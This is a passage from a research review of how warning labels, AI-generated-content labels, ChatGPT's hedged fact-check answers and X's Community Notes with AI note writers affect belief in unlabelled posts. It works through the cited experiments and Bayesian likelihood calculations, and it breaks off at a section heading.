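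Fact-checks still did better than the alternatives. In the American sample they were the only interventions that improved discernment, while in Poland news coverage worsened discernment when it gave no sense of how common misinformation is. Hoes and colleagues argue that even a small loss of belief in true information matters, because most people see far more true information than false. By a rough calculation from their American figures, the fact-checks that stressed the speaker remove more false belief than true belief if at least 23% of the claims a person sees are false. For news coverage without context, the threshold is 47%.

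Two things limit how far these results apply to labels in a feed. None of the statements that participants rated carried a label, and nobody could draw a conclusion from a missing one, so the experiments measure general doubt by itself. The doubt also faded quickly. When the researchers surveyed the American sample again a week later, all the effects had gone. (A later correction, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Author Correction*, adds funding from Meta, Facebook's parent company, to the article's declaration of interests.)

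General doubt and implied truth can operate at the same time. In the earlier Bayesian example, with a fifth of all claims checked, a missing warning raised belief from 50% to 55%. If warnings also make the reader distrust the whole feed, so that belief starts at 45%, the two effects cancel and belief in an unlabelled claim stays at 50%. When coverage is low, even slight suspicion is enough to hide the implied truth effect. With three quarters of claims checked, the starting belief would have to fall to 23% to hide it. If an experiment finds no change in average belief, both effects may therefore still be present, because the average cannot separate them.

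### Reviews and a partial replication

Reviews of warning labels focus on labelled posts. Martel and Rand (2023), in *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective*, conclude that labels reduce belief in misinformation and its spread, generally across party lines, and that the size of the benefit depends on the label's design and the labelled content. The abstract does not mention unlabelled posts.

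A year later the same two researchers pooled 21 experiments with 14,133 participants. *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) compared people who saw no labels with people who saw them on a high proportion of the false posts, and found that the warnings worked even for people who distrust fact-checkers. Participants also rated true posts, so such data could yield a pooled estimate of spillover far more precise than Clayton and colleagues' estimate. It would apply to feeds with much more labelling than Facebook's had in 2017.

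Altay and Gilardi's (2024) study of AI labels, *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, includes a near-replication. The study showed 16 headlines to each of 1,976 Americans, split into five groups. In one group, all eight false headlines carried a "False" label, so every unlabelled headline was true, and participants who noticed the pattern had good reason to believe those headlines. Yet this group's belief in the true headlines, and willingness to share them, did not differ significantly from those of the group without labels.

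This result counts against a strong implied truth effect but not against a weak one. With about 395 people in each group, comparisons between groups typically have a margin of error of about 0.13 on the study's six-point scale. The effect in Pennycook and colleagues' first study would be about 0.055 on that scale, which is within that margin. The study also labelled every false headline, so it could not test the harmful version of the effect, in which people believe false headlines more because they have no label.

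### Labels for AI-generated text and images

A label such as "AI-generated" indicates how someone made a text or picture, not whether its claim is true. A missing AI label can raise belief in a false claim only if readers infer that a person made the content, and then infer from this that the claim is true. The second inference is unreliable, since people lie without help from AI and often attach false captions to real photographs.

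In their first study, in 2023, Altay and Gilardi looked for this effect in headlines written by humans and versions of them written by ChatGPT. Depending on the condition, they put an AI label on all the AI headlines, on half of them, or on half of the AI headlines and half of the human ones. The AI label lowered ratings of accuracy and willingness to share by about 2.7% of the scale, compared with 9.3% for the "False" label. The AI label's effect depended little on whether the headline was true or whether AI had written it. The labels had no significant effect on unlabelled headlines, including those written by AI.

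The second study, in 2024, had 3,003 participants in the United States and Britain. AI labels again lowered ratings of the headlines that carried them, mainly because people assumed that AI had written the whole article. When the researchers explained that AI had only polished a journalist's text, the label had no significant effect. Ratings of unlabelled headlines rose by 0.04 points on the six-point scale, which was not significantly different from zero (interval −0.04 to 0.11). The rise was 0.8% of the scale, close to the 1.1% that Pennycook and colleagues found with warnings.

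An experiment with pictures gave a clearer result. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues surveyed 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union in April 2025 for *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2026). Each participant saw 24 simulated social media posts and said whether they believed the claim in each. There were six posts for each combination of a true or false claim with a human-made or AI-generated image. The control group saw no labels, and a second group saw "AI-Generated" on every AI image. In the last group, a third of the images were labelled wrongly, so some AI images had no label and some real photographs had one.

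Labels helped participants reject false claims with AI images. They rejected 84.9% of these claims when the image was labelled and 82.1% when it was not. But the groups that saw labels were more likely than the control group to believe false claims with human-made images (p = 0.002). The study's regression coefficients imply a rise of about three percentage points, roughly as large as the benefit. This may understate the spillover, because the calculation includes the real photographs that were wrongly labelled in the third group. If both effects are about three points, AI labels reduce overall belief in false illustrated posts only when more than about half of those posts have labelled AI images.

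People believed true claims less when the accompanying image was labelled as AI-generated, and labelling did not increase belief in true claims with human-made images. Overall, participants who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones (p = 0.046).

Höltervennhoff and colleagues offer two explanations for the increased belief in false claims with human-made images. One is an implied truth effect, in which people misread the AI label as a verdict on the claim and trust the platform to have marked all the false ones. The other is distraction, in which people looking for AI images may pay less attention to deception that doesn't involve AI. An implied truth effect should also have raised belief in true claims with human-made images. That belief did not rise, which counts somewhat in favour of distraction. A general distrust of the feed may have cancelled the rise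 for true claims, but it should then have reduced the rise for false ones too.

AI labels do not seem to create much general doubt. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, tested a label on a random sample of 3,861 British adults. Such a sample supports conclusions about a whole population much better than the volunteer samples used in most of these studies. Everyone read an article about a universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page, and half saw a note at the end saying that ChatGPT had generated it. The note lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and slightly reduced interest in the policy. It had no significant effect on support for the policy or on concern about misinformation online. Altay and Gilardi likewise found no loss of trust in the news. But each person in the British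 study read only one article, so Wang and colleagues could not test whether a label on one item changes belief in an unlabelled item next to it.

### What European law leaves unmarked

These findings matter for regulation because the European Union has made labels part of its response to synthetic media. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (Sekwenz, 2026) describes the duties under Article 50 of the AI Act. Companies that provide generative AI must support machine-readable marks, such as watermarks and signed metadata, which people scrolling through a feed do not see. Those who use AI to make a deepfake must disclose it visibly. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles real people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. A similar duty covers AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public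 interest.

The Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, lists measures that very large platforms can take against systemic risks. These include prominently marking deceptive generated or manipulated media and giving users an easy way to flag it.

Much false content falls outside these rules. An authentic photograph with a false caption needs no AI label, and neither does a false claim written by a person. AI-generated text is exempt if a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The AI Act's duty to disclose does not apply to people who use AI in a personal, non-professional capacity, although a platform may still mark what they post. Minor edits, such as noise reduction or colour correction, may not count as manipulation. Even in a feed that follows the rules perfectly, a reader would see marked AI images beside unmarked photographs with false captions,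 as participants did in the image experiment.

Platforms may also remove suspect media instead of labelling it. Sekwenz examined an EU database of platforms' moderation decisions. From September 2023 to April 2026, it received about 153 million entries on synthetic media. Of these, 130 million were for removals and only 1.4 million for labels. Several entries may concern the same post, and platforms may not report every label, so the figures are a poor measure of coverage. But they show that readers cannot tell how much checking goes on from the number of labels they see.

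### Conditions that may decide the direction

| Study | Message | Change in ratings of items without a label (% of scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Pennycook and colleagues, Study 1 | "Disputed" on half of false headlines | +1.1 (0.5 to 1.8) |
| Clayton and colleagues | "Disputed" on two thirds of false headlines | +0.7 (−2.3 to 3.7), false headlines |
| Clayton and colleagues | "Rated false" on two thirds of false headlines | +1.3 (−1.7 to 5.3), false headlines |
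| Clayton and colleagues | General warning, no tags | −2.7, false headlines; −4.0, true headlines |
| Hoes and colleagues, United States | Fact-checks that stress the speaker | −3.5 (−6.7 to −0.3), true statements |
| Altay and Gilardi, Study 2 | AI label on all AI headlines | +0.8 (−0.8 to 2.2), belief and sharing combined |
| Höltervennhoff and colleagues | AI label on all or most AI images | About +3 points, false claims with human-made images |

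*Converted from each study's own scale, with 95% confidence intervals where the studies give them. The last row is the change in the percentage who believed the claim.*

The evidence is strongest for the wording of the message. A general message about misinformation tends to lower belief in everything, while labels on particular items leave belief in the rest the same or slightly higher. Readers may treat a general message as information about the whole feed and a label as information about one post, which would explain the difference. The Hoes experiments are a partial exception, because their fact-checks addressed particular claims but still caused some general doubt. Among specific labels, the wording matters less for spillover than for the warning effect, since the estimates for "Disputed" and "Rated false" are too imprecise to tell apart.

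These experiments hardly test the effect of visible coverage, which in theory should matter a great deal. Altay and Gilardi labelled all the AI headlines in one group and half in another, and found no significant spillover in either. In the image experiment, a third of the AI images shown to one group had no label. That group's belief in claims with human-made images did not differ significantly from that of the group with complete and correct labels. One reason may be that participants could not tell when labels were missing. In the group with missing labels, 72% said they had noticed unlabelled AI images, but so did 67% of the fully labelled group. Being asked about unlabelled images may have suggested to participants that they had seen some. Even so, people who cannot recognise AI images cannot judge how many the platform has failed to label.

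What participants are told about the labelling policy can also determine whether an experiment can find an effect. In their second study, Altay and Gilardi told all participants, including the control group, that any AI-generated headlines would be labelled. The control group then saw no labels, so it had good reason to think that people had written all the headlines. Unlabelled headlines therefore meant the same thing in both groups, and the comparison could not show what readers infer from a missing label. In the image experiment, the control group learned only that some images might be AI-generated, while the other groups learned that the platform labels such images. Those groups could therefore infer something from a missing label that the control group could not. This difference in instructions could explain much of the difference in results.

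It is hard to say whether images themselves matter, because the two teams' experiments differed in more than the medium. Höltervennhoff and colleagues described the task as identifying posts with false claims, which may have encouraged people to treat any label as a clue to the answer. They also asked for a yes or no, while Altay and Gilardi used a six-point scale. The medium may still have played a part. A photograph can look like evidence in a way that a headline does not, so doubts about whether it is genuine may have more effect. Altay and Gilardi also suggest that people assume a headline is human-written unless told otherwise, in which case a missing label adds little information. Neither team tested text and images side by side under the same instructions.

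## ChatGPT as fact-checker: what an "unsure" answer does to belief

When someone asks an AI chatbot about a claim, it can give a hedged answer, which gives readers more information than a missing label but less than a verdict. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) tested how such answers affect belief. ChatGPT commented on every headline in the experiment, but more than a third of its answers didn't judge the headline true or false. The model, GPT-3.5, is long obsolete, so its error rates are out of date. Readers' responses are still relevant because few other experiments have measured how an AI's hedged answers about real news change belief.

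### Forty headlines, four conditions

DeVerna and colleagues recruited Americans through the survey company Qualtrics, with quotas for age, gender, race, education and party. The 2,159 people in the final sample all saw the same 40 political stories, laid out like social media posts. Twenty were true reports from mainstream outlets, and 20 were false stories collected from the fact-checking site Snopes, many of them satire. About half the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the rest said whether they would share it.

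On 25 January 2023, the researchers showed ChatGPT each headline once and asked whether it was likely to be true. Three groups of participants took part in March 2023. The control group saw no answers, a "forced" group saw ChatGPT's answer under every headline, and an "optional" group could click to see it. A year later, the researchers added a fourth group, which saw fact-checks written by people, at the request of the journal's reviewers.

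Three of the researchers sorted ChatGPT's answers into "true", "false" and "unsure". A typical "unsure" answer was that the event was possible but ChatGPT had no information on whether it had happened.

| Headlines | ChatGPT: "true" | ChatGPT: "unsure" | ChatGPT: "false" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false | 0 | 2 | 18 |

ChatGPT's answers did not improve discernment. In the forced group, discernment in belief was 4.5 percentage points lower than in the control group (95% confidence interval −10.0 to 0.9), and in the optional group it was 0.3 points lower. Human fact-checks raised it by 18.1 points (12.0 to 24.0). ChatGPT's answers changed discernment in sharing by less than a point, while human fact-checks raised it by 9.0 points.

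This does not show that people trust human fact-checkers more than AI, because the instructions did not identify who had written the human checks. Those checks began by stating plainly whether the claim was true or false, and they were right about all 40 headlines, whereas ChatGPT gave the right verdict on 21. Most of their benefit, 15.6 of the 18.1 points, came from greater belief in true headlines, and ChatGPT confirmed only three of those. *Fact-check?* (2026), a study of requests for verification, cites other evidence that confirming accurate content can strengthen belief in it.

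### How belief changed with each kind of answer

DeVerna and colleagues then compared the forced and control groups separately for each kind of answer, an analysis they had not planned in advance. Belief in true headlines that ChatGPT called false fell by 12.75 points (interval 6.89 to 18.67). Belief in false headlines on which it was unsure rose by 9.12 points (1.69 to 16.35), and willingness to share them rose by 9.77. The one clear benefit was that willingness to share true headlines rose by 11.09 points when ChatGPT confirmed them. A regression in the supplement, which adjusts for age and education, gives similar estimates and covers all five combinations.

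| Headline and answer | Number of headlines | Change in belief (points) | Change in sharing (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, called "true" | 3 | +4.8 | +9.1 |
| True, "unsure" | 13 | +1.2 | +4.5 |
| True, called "false" | 4 | −12.0 | +1.5 |
| False, "unsure" | 2 | +9.8 | +7.8 |
| False, called "false" | 18 | +2.9 | +4.7 |

*Forced group compared with the control group, from the supplement of DeVerna and colleagues.*

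These estimates, weighted by the number of headlines, add up to the 4.5-point fall in discernment. Only two false headlines got hedged answers, so they account for about one point of the fall.

The last row is odd, since telling people that a false headline was false did not reduce their belief in it. The supplement even marks the 2.9-point rise as significant. However, when the regression allows for repeated answers from the same people and to the same headlines, the standard error is three times as large and the result could easily be chance. Human checks barely reduced belief in false headlines either. Warnings usually do better than this. In the 21 experiments that Martel and Rand pooled, they cut belief in false information by nearly 28%, according to Glauser (2026), in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*

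The attention check may be part of the explanation. The researchers told participants to answer "yes" to an invented headline about a yellow sky, and excluded those who did not. In the groups with usable records, 50% to 67% of people failed. But anyone who answered "yes" to everything passed, so the final sample may contain many people whose answers no fact-check could have changed, which would have weakened every effect in the study.

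ChatGPT's answers also offered little evidence. Most of its "false" answers called the claim highly unlikely and advised readers to look for credible sources. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which chatbots weakened belief in conspiracy theories by giving people factual counterevidence. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people without it, the effect disappeared. An AI fact-checker that cites evidence might therefore do better than ChatGPT did in 2023.

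### The hedge as evidence

ChatGPT was unsure about 65% of the true headlines and 10% of the false ones, so an "unsure" answer had a likelihood ratio of 6.5 in favour of the headline being true. A reader who knew this record and initially gave a headline a 50% chance of being true should have raised that to about 87% after seeing an "unsure" answer. This matches the share of "unsure" headlines that were true, which was 13 of 15.

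By the same reasoning, a "false" verdict should have lowered belief to 18%, because four of the 22 headlines that ChatGPT called false were true. A reader who starts at 50% on every headline, uses this whole record, and treats a "true" verdict as certain would end with an average belief of 75% in true headlines and 25% in false ones, a discernment of 50 points. A reader who uses the verdicts in the same way but ignores the "unsure" answers would end at 51% and 21%, a discernment of 30 points. Knowing how to interpret the "unsure" answers therefore adds 20 points, slightly more than the human checks added.

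ChatGPT's measured accuracy depends heavily on how one scores its "unsure" answers. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reuses the data, counts every "unsure" as an error and puts the accuracy at 52%. If one counts every "unsure" as "true" instead, 34 of the 40 answers are correct, or 85%. In 2024, DeVerna and colleagues made a later version of ChatGPT-3.5 answer only "true" or "false", and it got 63% right, or 65% when it also had to give reasons. The comparison is rough because the versions differed, but the "unsure" answers seem to have contained information that was lost when the model had to choose.

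Participants did not use that information. The regression implies that about 30% of the control group believed a typical false headline and nearly 70% believed a typical true one. If these shares were one reader's degrees of belief, a likelihood ratio of 6.5 would raise them to about 74% and 94%. "Unsure" answers actually raised belief by about ten points for the two false headlines and one point for the 13 true ones. DeVerna and colleagues count the ten-point rise as harm. It was harmful for those two headlines, but a reader who knew ChatGPT's record would have believed them even more. That reader would also have gained much more confidence in the true headlines than the participants did.

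Some readers may have taken "unsure" to mean that a claim was about as likely to be true as false. They would then have believed implausible headlines more and plausible ones less, a pattern that fits the estimates somewhat better than a general shift towards belief. DeVerna and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people may take an uncertain fact-check as a sign that the claim is false, but their own results do not fit that pattern.

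### Could readers have known the record?

Participants had little chance to learn whether an "unsure" answer made a headline more or less likely to be true. In the introduction to ChatGPT, they read only that it was not perfect and might not always be accurate, and nobody told them during the survey which headlines were true. They could see that ChatGPT often answered "false" and hardly ever "true", so an attentive reader might have concluded that a headline it did not call false was probably true. This is the inference behind the implied truth effect, with an "unsure" answer in place of a missing label. But it should have raised belief in true headlines with "unsure" answers too, and belief in those headlines hardly changed.

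Some of the answers hinted at why ChatGPT was unsure by mentioning its "knowledge cut off", the date after which it had no information. Many of the true headlines came from August and September 2022, after that date. The false ones tended to be older, and many were absurd enough to reject without any knowledge of the news. DeVerna and colleagues suggest that the headlines' age may explain the difference in accuracy, and call the difficulty of judging new events the "breaking news problem".

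If so, the ratio of 6.5 depended on the researchers' choice of headlines as much as on the model. ChatGPT would probably have answered "unsure" to a plausible lie about last week's news as often as to a true report. In a feed full of such lies, the likelihood ratio of an "unsure" answer could be close to 1. The share of claims that are true matters too. If only one in ten is true, an "unsure" answer should raise belief from 10% to just 42%, even with a ratio of 6.5.

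The record also changed when the researchers put the original question to ChatGPT-3.5 again in 2024, this time through OpenAI's programming interface instead of the website. It was unsure about 19 of the 20 true headlines and 12 of the 20 false ones. The likelihood ratio was then 1.6, which would raise a reader's belief that a headline was true from 50% to only 61%. Anyone relying on the 2023 record would have taken the new "unsure" answers as far stronger evidence of truth than they were. New measurements are needed for later chatbots, many of which can search the web.

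### What two false headlines can show

The ratio of 6.5 is imprecise because ChatGPT answered "unsure" on only two false headlines. A third would have reduced the ratio to 4.3, and one fewer would have doubled it to 13. A standard approximate 95% interval runs from about 1.7 to 25, which corresponds to a justified belief of 63% to 96%.

The evidence that "unsure" answers raise belief in falsehoods comes from the same two headlines. One said that a group called Blacks 4 Trump had used blackface to fake having Black members, and the other said that a Trump voter wanted Taco Bell closed for being "too Mexican". Both came from satirical websites, whose names the researchers left out of their questions to ChatGPT. Both also favoured the Democrats, although the full set of 40 headlines was balanced by party.

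ChatGPT's answers to these two also went beyond saying it was unsure. The first explained why blackface is racist and predicted strong condemnation if the story was true. The second began by saying that a person with racist views might well want such a thing. Readers may have taken these remarks as partial support, and an answer that said only "I could not verify this" might have had a different effect.

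Adding participants would not solve this problem. The interval of 1.69 to 16.35 points reflects how much the result might vary with other participants, but not with other headlines. There were so few headlines in this category that the regression on sharing could not produce a standard error for them. The experiment gives good reason to suspect that an "unsure" answer can make a false claim more believable, but it does not reliably estimate how often this happens or by how much.

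### Readers who chose to look

In the optional group, people who opened ChatGPT's answer to a false headline were more likely to believe the headline than people who did not, by 29 points when the answer was correctly "false" and 28 points when it was "unsure". People who opened answers were also 29 to 39 points more willing to share the headlines, whatever the answer was.

These differences do not show that the answers caused belief, because participants chose which ones to open. The instructions offered ChatGPT's help "if you are unsure", so someone who half believed a headline had more reason to click than someone who recognised it as satire. About half the participants opened an average of 36.7 of the 40 answers, and the rest opened an average of 7.5. The comparison is therefore largely between these two groups, who may have differed in trust, curiosity or eagerness to share before they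 saw any answer.

Because participants were randomly assigned to groups, we can check whether opening an answer caused the 29-point difference in belief in false headlines. Participants in the belief experiment opened 54% of the answers on average. If opening one raised belief in a false headline by 29 points, average belief in false headlines should have been about 16 points higher in the optional group than in the control group. The difference estimated by the regression was half a point. Nearly all of the 29 points must therefore reflect who chose to open answers and which headlines they chose. The same caution applies to any data on people who choose to consult a chatbot.

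### AI as the source of a warning

DeVerna and colleagues varied accuracy, wording and source together, so their experiment cannot show whether people discount a warning because it comes from AI. Horne (2024) varied only the source in *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* In May 2023, 2,049 American users of Facebook or Twitter each saw four true and four false posts. Most participants saw warnings on all four false posts, from fact-checkers, an AI tool, other users or the platform. A control group saw none.

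All four kinds of warning reduced trust in false posts. On a scale from −1 to 1, AI warnings lowered it by 0.14, fact-checkers' warnings by 0.12, other users' by 0.11 and the platform's by 0.10. AI's small lead over the other sources was not significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. According to the abstract, AI warnings were also the most effective at reducing sharing, but in the article's own estimates, warnings from fact-checkers and the platform reduced it very slightly more. An earlier experiment that Horne discusses found AI warnings the least effective at discouraging sharing.

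The source of a warning mattered more to people who distrusted news organisations. Among them, AI warnings had more than twice the effect of warnings from fact-checkers or other users, and the platform's warnings had no significant effect. Among people with more trust in the news, AI warnings worked no better than the others. This may be because sceptics see AI as independent of the media they distrust.

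*AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (Hoq, Facciani and Weninger, 2025) reports a similar result from a study of 1,000 people and 21 political headlines. Ratings from Ground News, which classifies media bias, influenced conservatives less than others, while ChatGPT's assessments influenced people about equally across the political spectrum. Despite the paper's title, the Ground News ratings raised average perceived accuracy slightly more than ChatGPT's assessments did.

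AI's advantage among sceptics might not hold for a real system. Horne's imaginary AI tool flagged every false post and made no mistakes. Epstein, Foppiani and colleagues (2021), in *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?*, made the same assumption about a system that combined AI with ratings from ordinary users. Its warnings improved discernment in sharing among 1,473 Americans, and explaining the system seemed to help a little more. Neither experiment shows how people respond to an AI that makes visible errors or often gives an "unsure" answer.

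### Hedged wording and stated confidence

More recent experiments have varied how confident an AI sounds. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, asked 304 Americans to judge factual claims and opinions on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after reading an AI's answer. The researchers had a language model write each answer in hesitant, neutral and assertive tones without changing its content. Hesitant answers moved beliefs towards the AI's position by 10.6 points on average, compared with 15.6 for neutral answers and 13.2 for assertive ones. Participants were also more likely to move away from the AI's position after a hesitant answer (22.7% of cases) than after a neutral one (17.6%).

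Hesitant wording therefore weakened the AI's influence by about a third. But these answers still took a side. One said that the 2016 Olympics "might be" in Rio de Janeiro, whereas ChatGPT's "unsure" answers gave no verdict. The averages also combine facts with opinions. On the facts, the AI was always right, so hesitant wording moved readers less toward the correct answer. If the AI had sometimes been wrong, the same wording could have made readers less likely to be misled.

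An AI can also state its confidence as a number. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people saw an AI's verdicts on eight claims, each with a percentage for its certainty, and decided whether to use the verdict or do more research. They used 63% of the verdicts with certainty above 50%, and 47% of those below. Explaining in words why the AI was uncertain made no significant difference to how often people relied on it.

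The researchers had chosen the claims so that high-certainty verdicts were right no more often than low-certainty ones. The percentages therefore did not indicate which verdicts were correct in this set, but participants could not know that and used them as a guide anyway. The source material, which they could open on the same screen, probably helped them more. Most participants opened every document, and they used 73% of the correct verdicts but only 36% of the incorrect ones. Warren and colleagues measured reliance on the AI, not belief in the claims, so participants who decided to do more research could have held any level of belief.

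The study by Hoq and colleagues comes closer to testing a verdict of "not enough evidence". In that experiment, ChatGPT assessed headlines as accurate, somewhat accurate, unverified or inaccurate. Participants' belief ratings followed the same order, with "unverified" headlines below "somewhat accurate" ones and above "inaccurate" ones. However, the analysis does not compare "unverified" headlines with the same headlines shown without a label, so it does not show whether the label raised or lowered belief in them. ChatGPT may also have given the label to headlines that already looked doubtful.

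Whether an AI's hedges help people depends on which contributions it hedges. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) tested this in a task unrelated to fact-checking, in which people could accept or reject an AI's contributions. When the researchers hedged all the wrong contributions and no others, acceptance of the wrong ones fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct ones barely changed. The researchers also let the AI hedge according to its own uncertainty, and 13 of its 42 hedges were on correct contributions. Acceptance then fell by 16 points for the errors it had hedged and by 18 points for correct contributions overall. Neither change was statistically significant, but their similar sizes suggest that the misplaced hedges made people more cautious without making them better at spotting errors.

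## Community Notes on X: AI writers and a rule against showing "accurate" verdicts

AI systems write some of the warnings that appear publicly under posts on X, formerly Twitter, through a programme called Community Notes. Volunteers in the programme write short notes with sources about other people's posts, and X shows a note if enough volunteers with different views find it helpful. Since September 2025, automated accounts called **AI note writers** have also been able to draft notes, but people's ratings still determine which notes appear. A displayed note works much like a warning label, and most posts don't have one.

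### From draft to displayed note

A contributor who drafts a note must classify the post as "potentially misleading" or "not misleading", and then add an explanation and links. A note that calls the post misleading is a flagging note, and one that calls it not misleading is a verifying note. Other contributors rate the draft as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X's scoring program, whose code and data are public, then fits a model to the ratings. In simplified form, it predicts the rating that person u gives to note n as

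μ + i<sub>u</sub> + i<sub>n</sub> + f<sub>u</sub>f<sub>n</sub>

Here μ is the average rating, i<sub>u</sub> is how generous the rater is, f<sub>u</sub> is the rater's viewpoint and f<sub>n</sub> is how strongly the note appeals to that viewpoint. The program learns viewpoints only from past ratings, but *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that these viewpoints closely match political leaning. The remaining term, i<sub>n</sub>, is the note's helpfulness score. X displays the note if this score is high enough.

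Suppose 90 left-leaning raters call a note helpful and 10 right-leaning raters call it unhelpful. A simple vote would give the note 90% approval. The model attributes the split to viewpoint and estimates that a rater in the middle would have about a 50% chance of approving it, so the note would probably stay hidden.

Many notes never appear because too few people rate them. The model pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero, and in practice a note needs about ten ratings to appear, according to X's team (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*). In June 2026, 54% of undecided notes had fewer than ten ratings. The other 46% had enough ratings but not enough agreement.

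*AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026), a study for the R Street Institute, an American think tank, counted 423,915 notes written between September 2025 and March 2026. X displayed fewer than 10% of them. For notes written by people, the rate was 11.2% on celebrities and entertainment but only 5.7% on politics, where raters are more likely to disagree. A displayed note can also disappear if later ratings lower its score. The Columbia Journalism Review found users organising on Telegram to make notes disappear this way.

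### Notes that X never displays

Only flagging notes can appear publicly under a post. X shows verifying notes only to other raters, as additional information. Morgan Wack and Patrick Warren trace the history of this rule in *Fact-check?*, the study of verification requests mentioned earlier. X stopped assigning any status to verifying notes in March 2022, because raters often said the post didn't need a note. It revised the rating form on 3 October 2022 and began giving some verifying notes a status again, expanding this from 25 November. But it has not restored the "Helpful" status, which a note needs to appear publicly. According to its documentation, X plans to allow that status for verifying notes while it continues to evaluate the quality of its ranking and the value of such notes to users.

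The rule is visible in the public scoring code. Wack and Warren examined the August 2026 version and found two rules that can get a note displayed. Both have the setting "onlyApplyToNotesThatSayTweetIsMisleading" switched on. The three general rules that reject notes have it switched off, and a further rule specifically rejects low-scoring verifying notes. Ratings can therefore get a verifying note rejected, but even good ones can't get it displayed.

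X's stated reason fits the ratings poorly. In 2022, raters who found a note unhelpful said the post didn't need one in 11.2% of cases for verifying notes and 49.4% for flagging notes. These figures cover the whole year, so the months before the pause may have looked different. Raters did find verifying notes helpful less often, in 43% of ratings that year compared with 58% for flagging notes. In 2026, the gap was about 12 points.

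Volunteers spend a lot of effort on verifying notes, which nobody outside the programme will see. These notes received about 18% of all ratings on notes written in 2025, by a calculation from Wack and Warren's figures. According to Purnell, AI note writers can't submit verifying notes because X's interface for them accepts only notes that call a post misleading. As AI writers' output grew, verifying notes fell from 24% of all notes written in 2024 to 14% in the first nine months of 2026.

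### What happened to 29,294 questioned posts

Wack and Warren wanted to know how much of what people doubt is true, and how Community Notes deals with it. They took a 10% random sample of replies from January and February 2026 in which users asked Grok, X's AI assistant, whether a post was true, which gave 47,899 queries. They dropped posts that were no longer available by August and posts that were themselves replies, which rarely get notes, leaving 36,675 queries about 29,294 posts. They matched these posts with the notes data released on 1 October, so every post had at least seven months to attract a note.

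Contributors had written a note of some kind on 15.6% of the posts, but X displayed one on only 3.3%, or 968 posts. Disagreement probably explains part of the difference. Posts on politics and government were more likely than average to have a note (20.2%) but less likely to have one displayed (2.7%). For technology posts, the figures were 15.2% and 5.1%.

Contributors also wrote 2,981 verifying notes on 1,557 of the posts, and X displayed none of them. Raters called these notes helpful in 60.6% of ratings, compared with 50.0% for the flagging notes in the sample. But the verifying notes would not have been a good guide to which posts were true, because contributors wrote them on 5.0% of the posts that Grok classified as true and 6.6% of those it classified as false. Raters also scored the ones on false posts slightly higher. Some contributors may use a verifying note mainly to object to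 someone else's flagging note.

Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 posts and judged 51.4% of them true. For most other posts, its answer was mixed or the researchers could not recover one. By contrast, only 8% of verdicts were "true" in a database of some 116,000 claims checked by 39 professional fact-checking organisations. The main exception was Wisconsin Watch, which answers readers' questions and found 73.7% of the claims it checked to be true. This suggests that the low share elsewhere comes largely from how fact-checkers choose claims, although the comparison can't prove it.

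In this study, "true" and "false" refer to Grok's verdicts, which may be wrong. The researchers used another AI model, Claude, to classify Grok's replies. Where Claude and a human coder both read a reply as a clear verdict, they agreed at least 95% of the time. To check whether the verdicts themselves were correct, the researchers had a third model, Perplexity, judge 600 of the queried claims independently. Among the claims it could settle, Perplexity agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. The models may share some mistakes, so these figures could overstate Grok's accuracy.

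### How much a missing note should count

X displayed a note on 7.0% of the posts that Grok judged false and 1.6% of those it judged true. Notes were therefore missing from 93.0% of false posts and 98.4% of true ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.06 in favor of a post without a note being true. A reader who thinks a questioned post has a 51.4% chance of being true should raise that estimate to only 52.8% if it has no note. A displayed note is much stronger evidence and should lower the estimate to about 19%.

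A missing note should raise belief in a post only slightly, because just 4.2% of the posts with a clear verdict had a displayed note. Even if all of those posts were false, belief in the others should rise only from 51.4% to 53.7% (0.514 / 0.958).

| Posts | Judged true | Judged false, with note | Judged true, with note | Justified belief if no note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All with a clear verdict | 51.4% | 7.0% | 1.6% | 52.8% |
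| Weighted by likes | 50.7% | 11.1% | 2.1% | 53.1% |
| When a user first asked Grok | 51.4% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 51.5% |
| If coverage doubled | 51.4% | 14.0% | 3.2% | 54.3% |

*Calculated from the results of Wack and Warren. The third row assumes that early notes fell on true and false posts in the same proportions as later ones.*

The row for likes matters because readers see popular posts more often, and popular posts get more notes. The third row reflects how late notes appear. Only 55 of the 968 posts had displayed a note before a user first asked Grok about them, and the median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after that question. Readers therefore learn almost nothing from a missing note when people are just beginning to question a claim.

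The starting belief of 51.4% applies only to posts that somebody questioned. If a reader thinks an ordinary post is 80% likely to be true, the same likelihood ratio would raise that belief to 81%.

A displayed note doesn't always mean that a post's main claim is false, either. Wack and Warren had Claude classify the 171 displayed notes on posts that Grok had judged true. By Claude's classification, 57% of the notes called the central claim false, contradicting Grok, and another 37% objected only to the framing, missing context, outdated information or a detail. No human checked this classification. If some notes address only context, readers could also take the absence of a note to mean that a post leaves out nothing important, which is a stronger inference than that its claim is true.

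### How AI came to write half of the displayed notes

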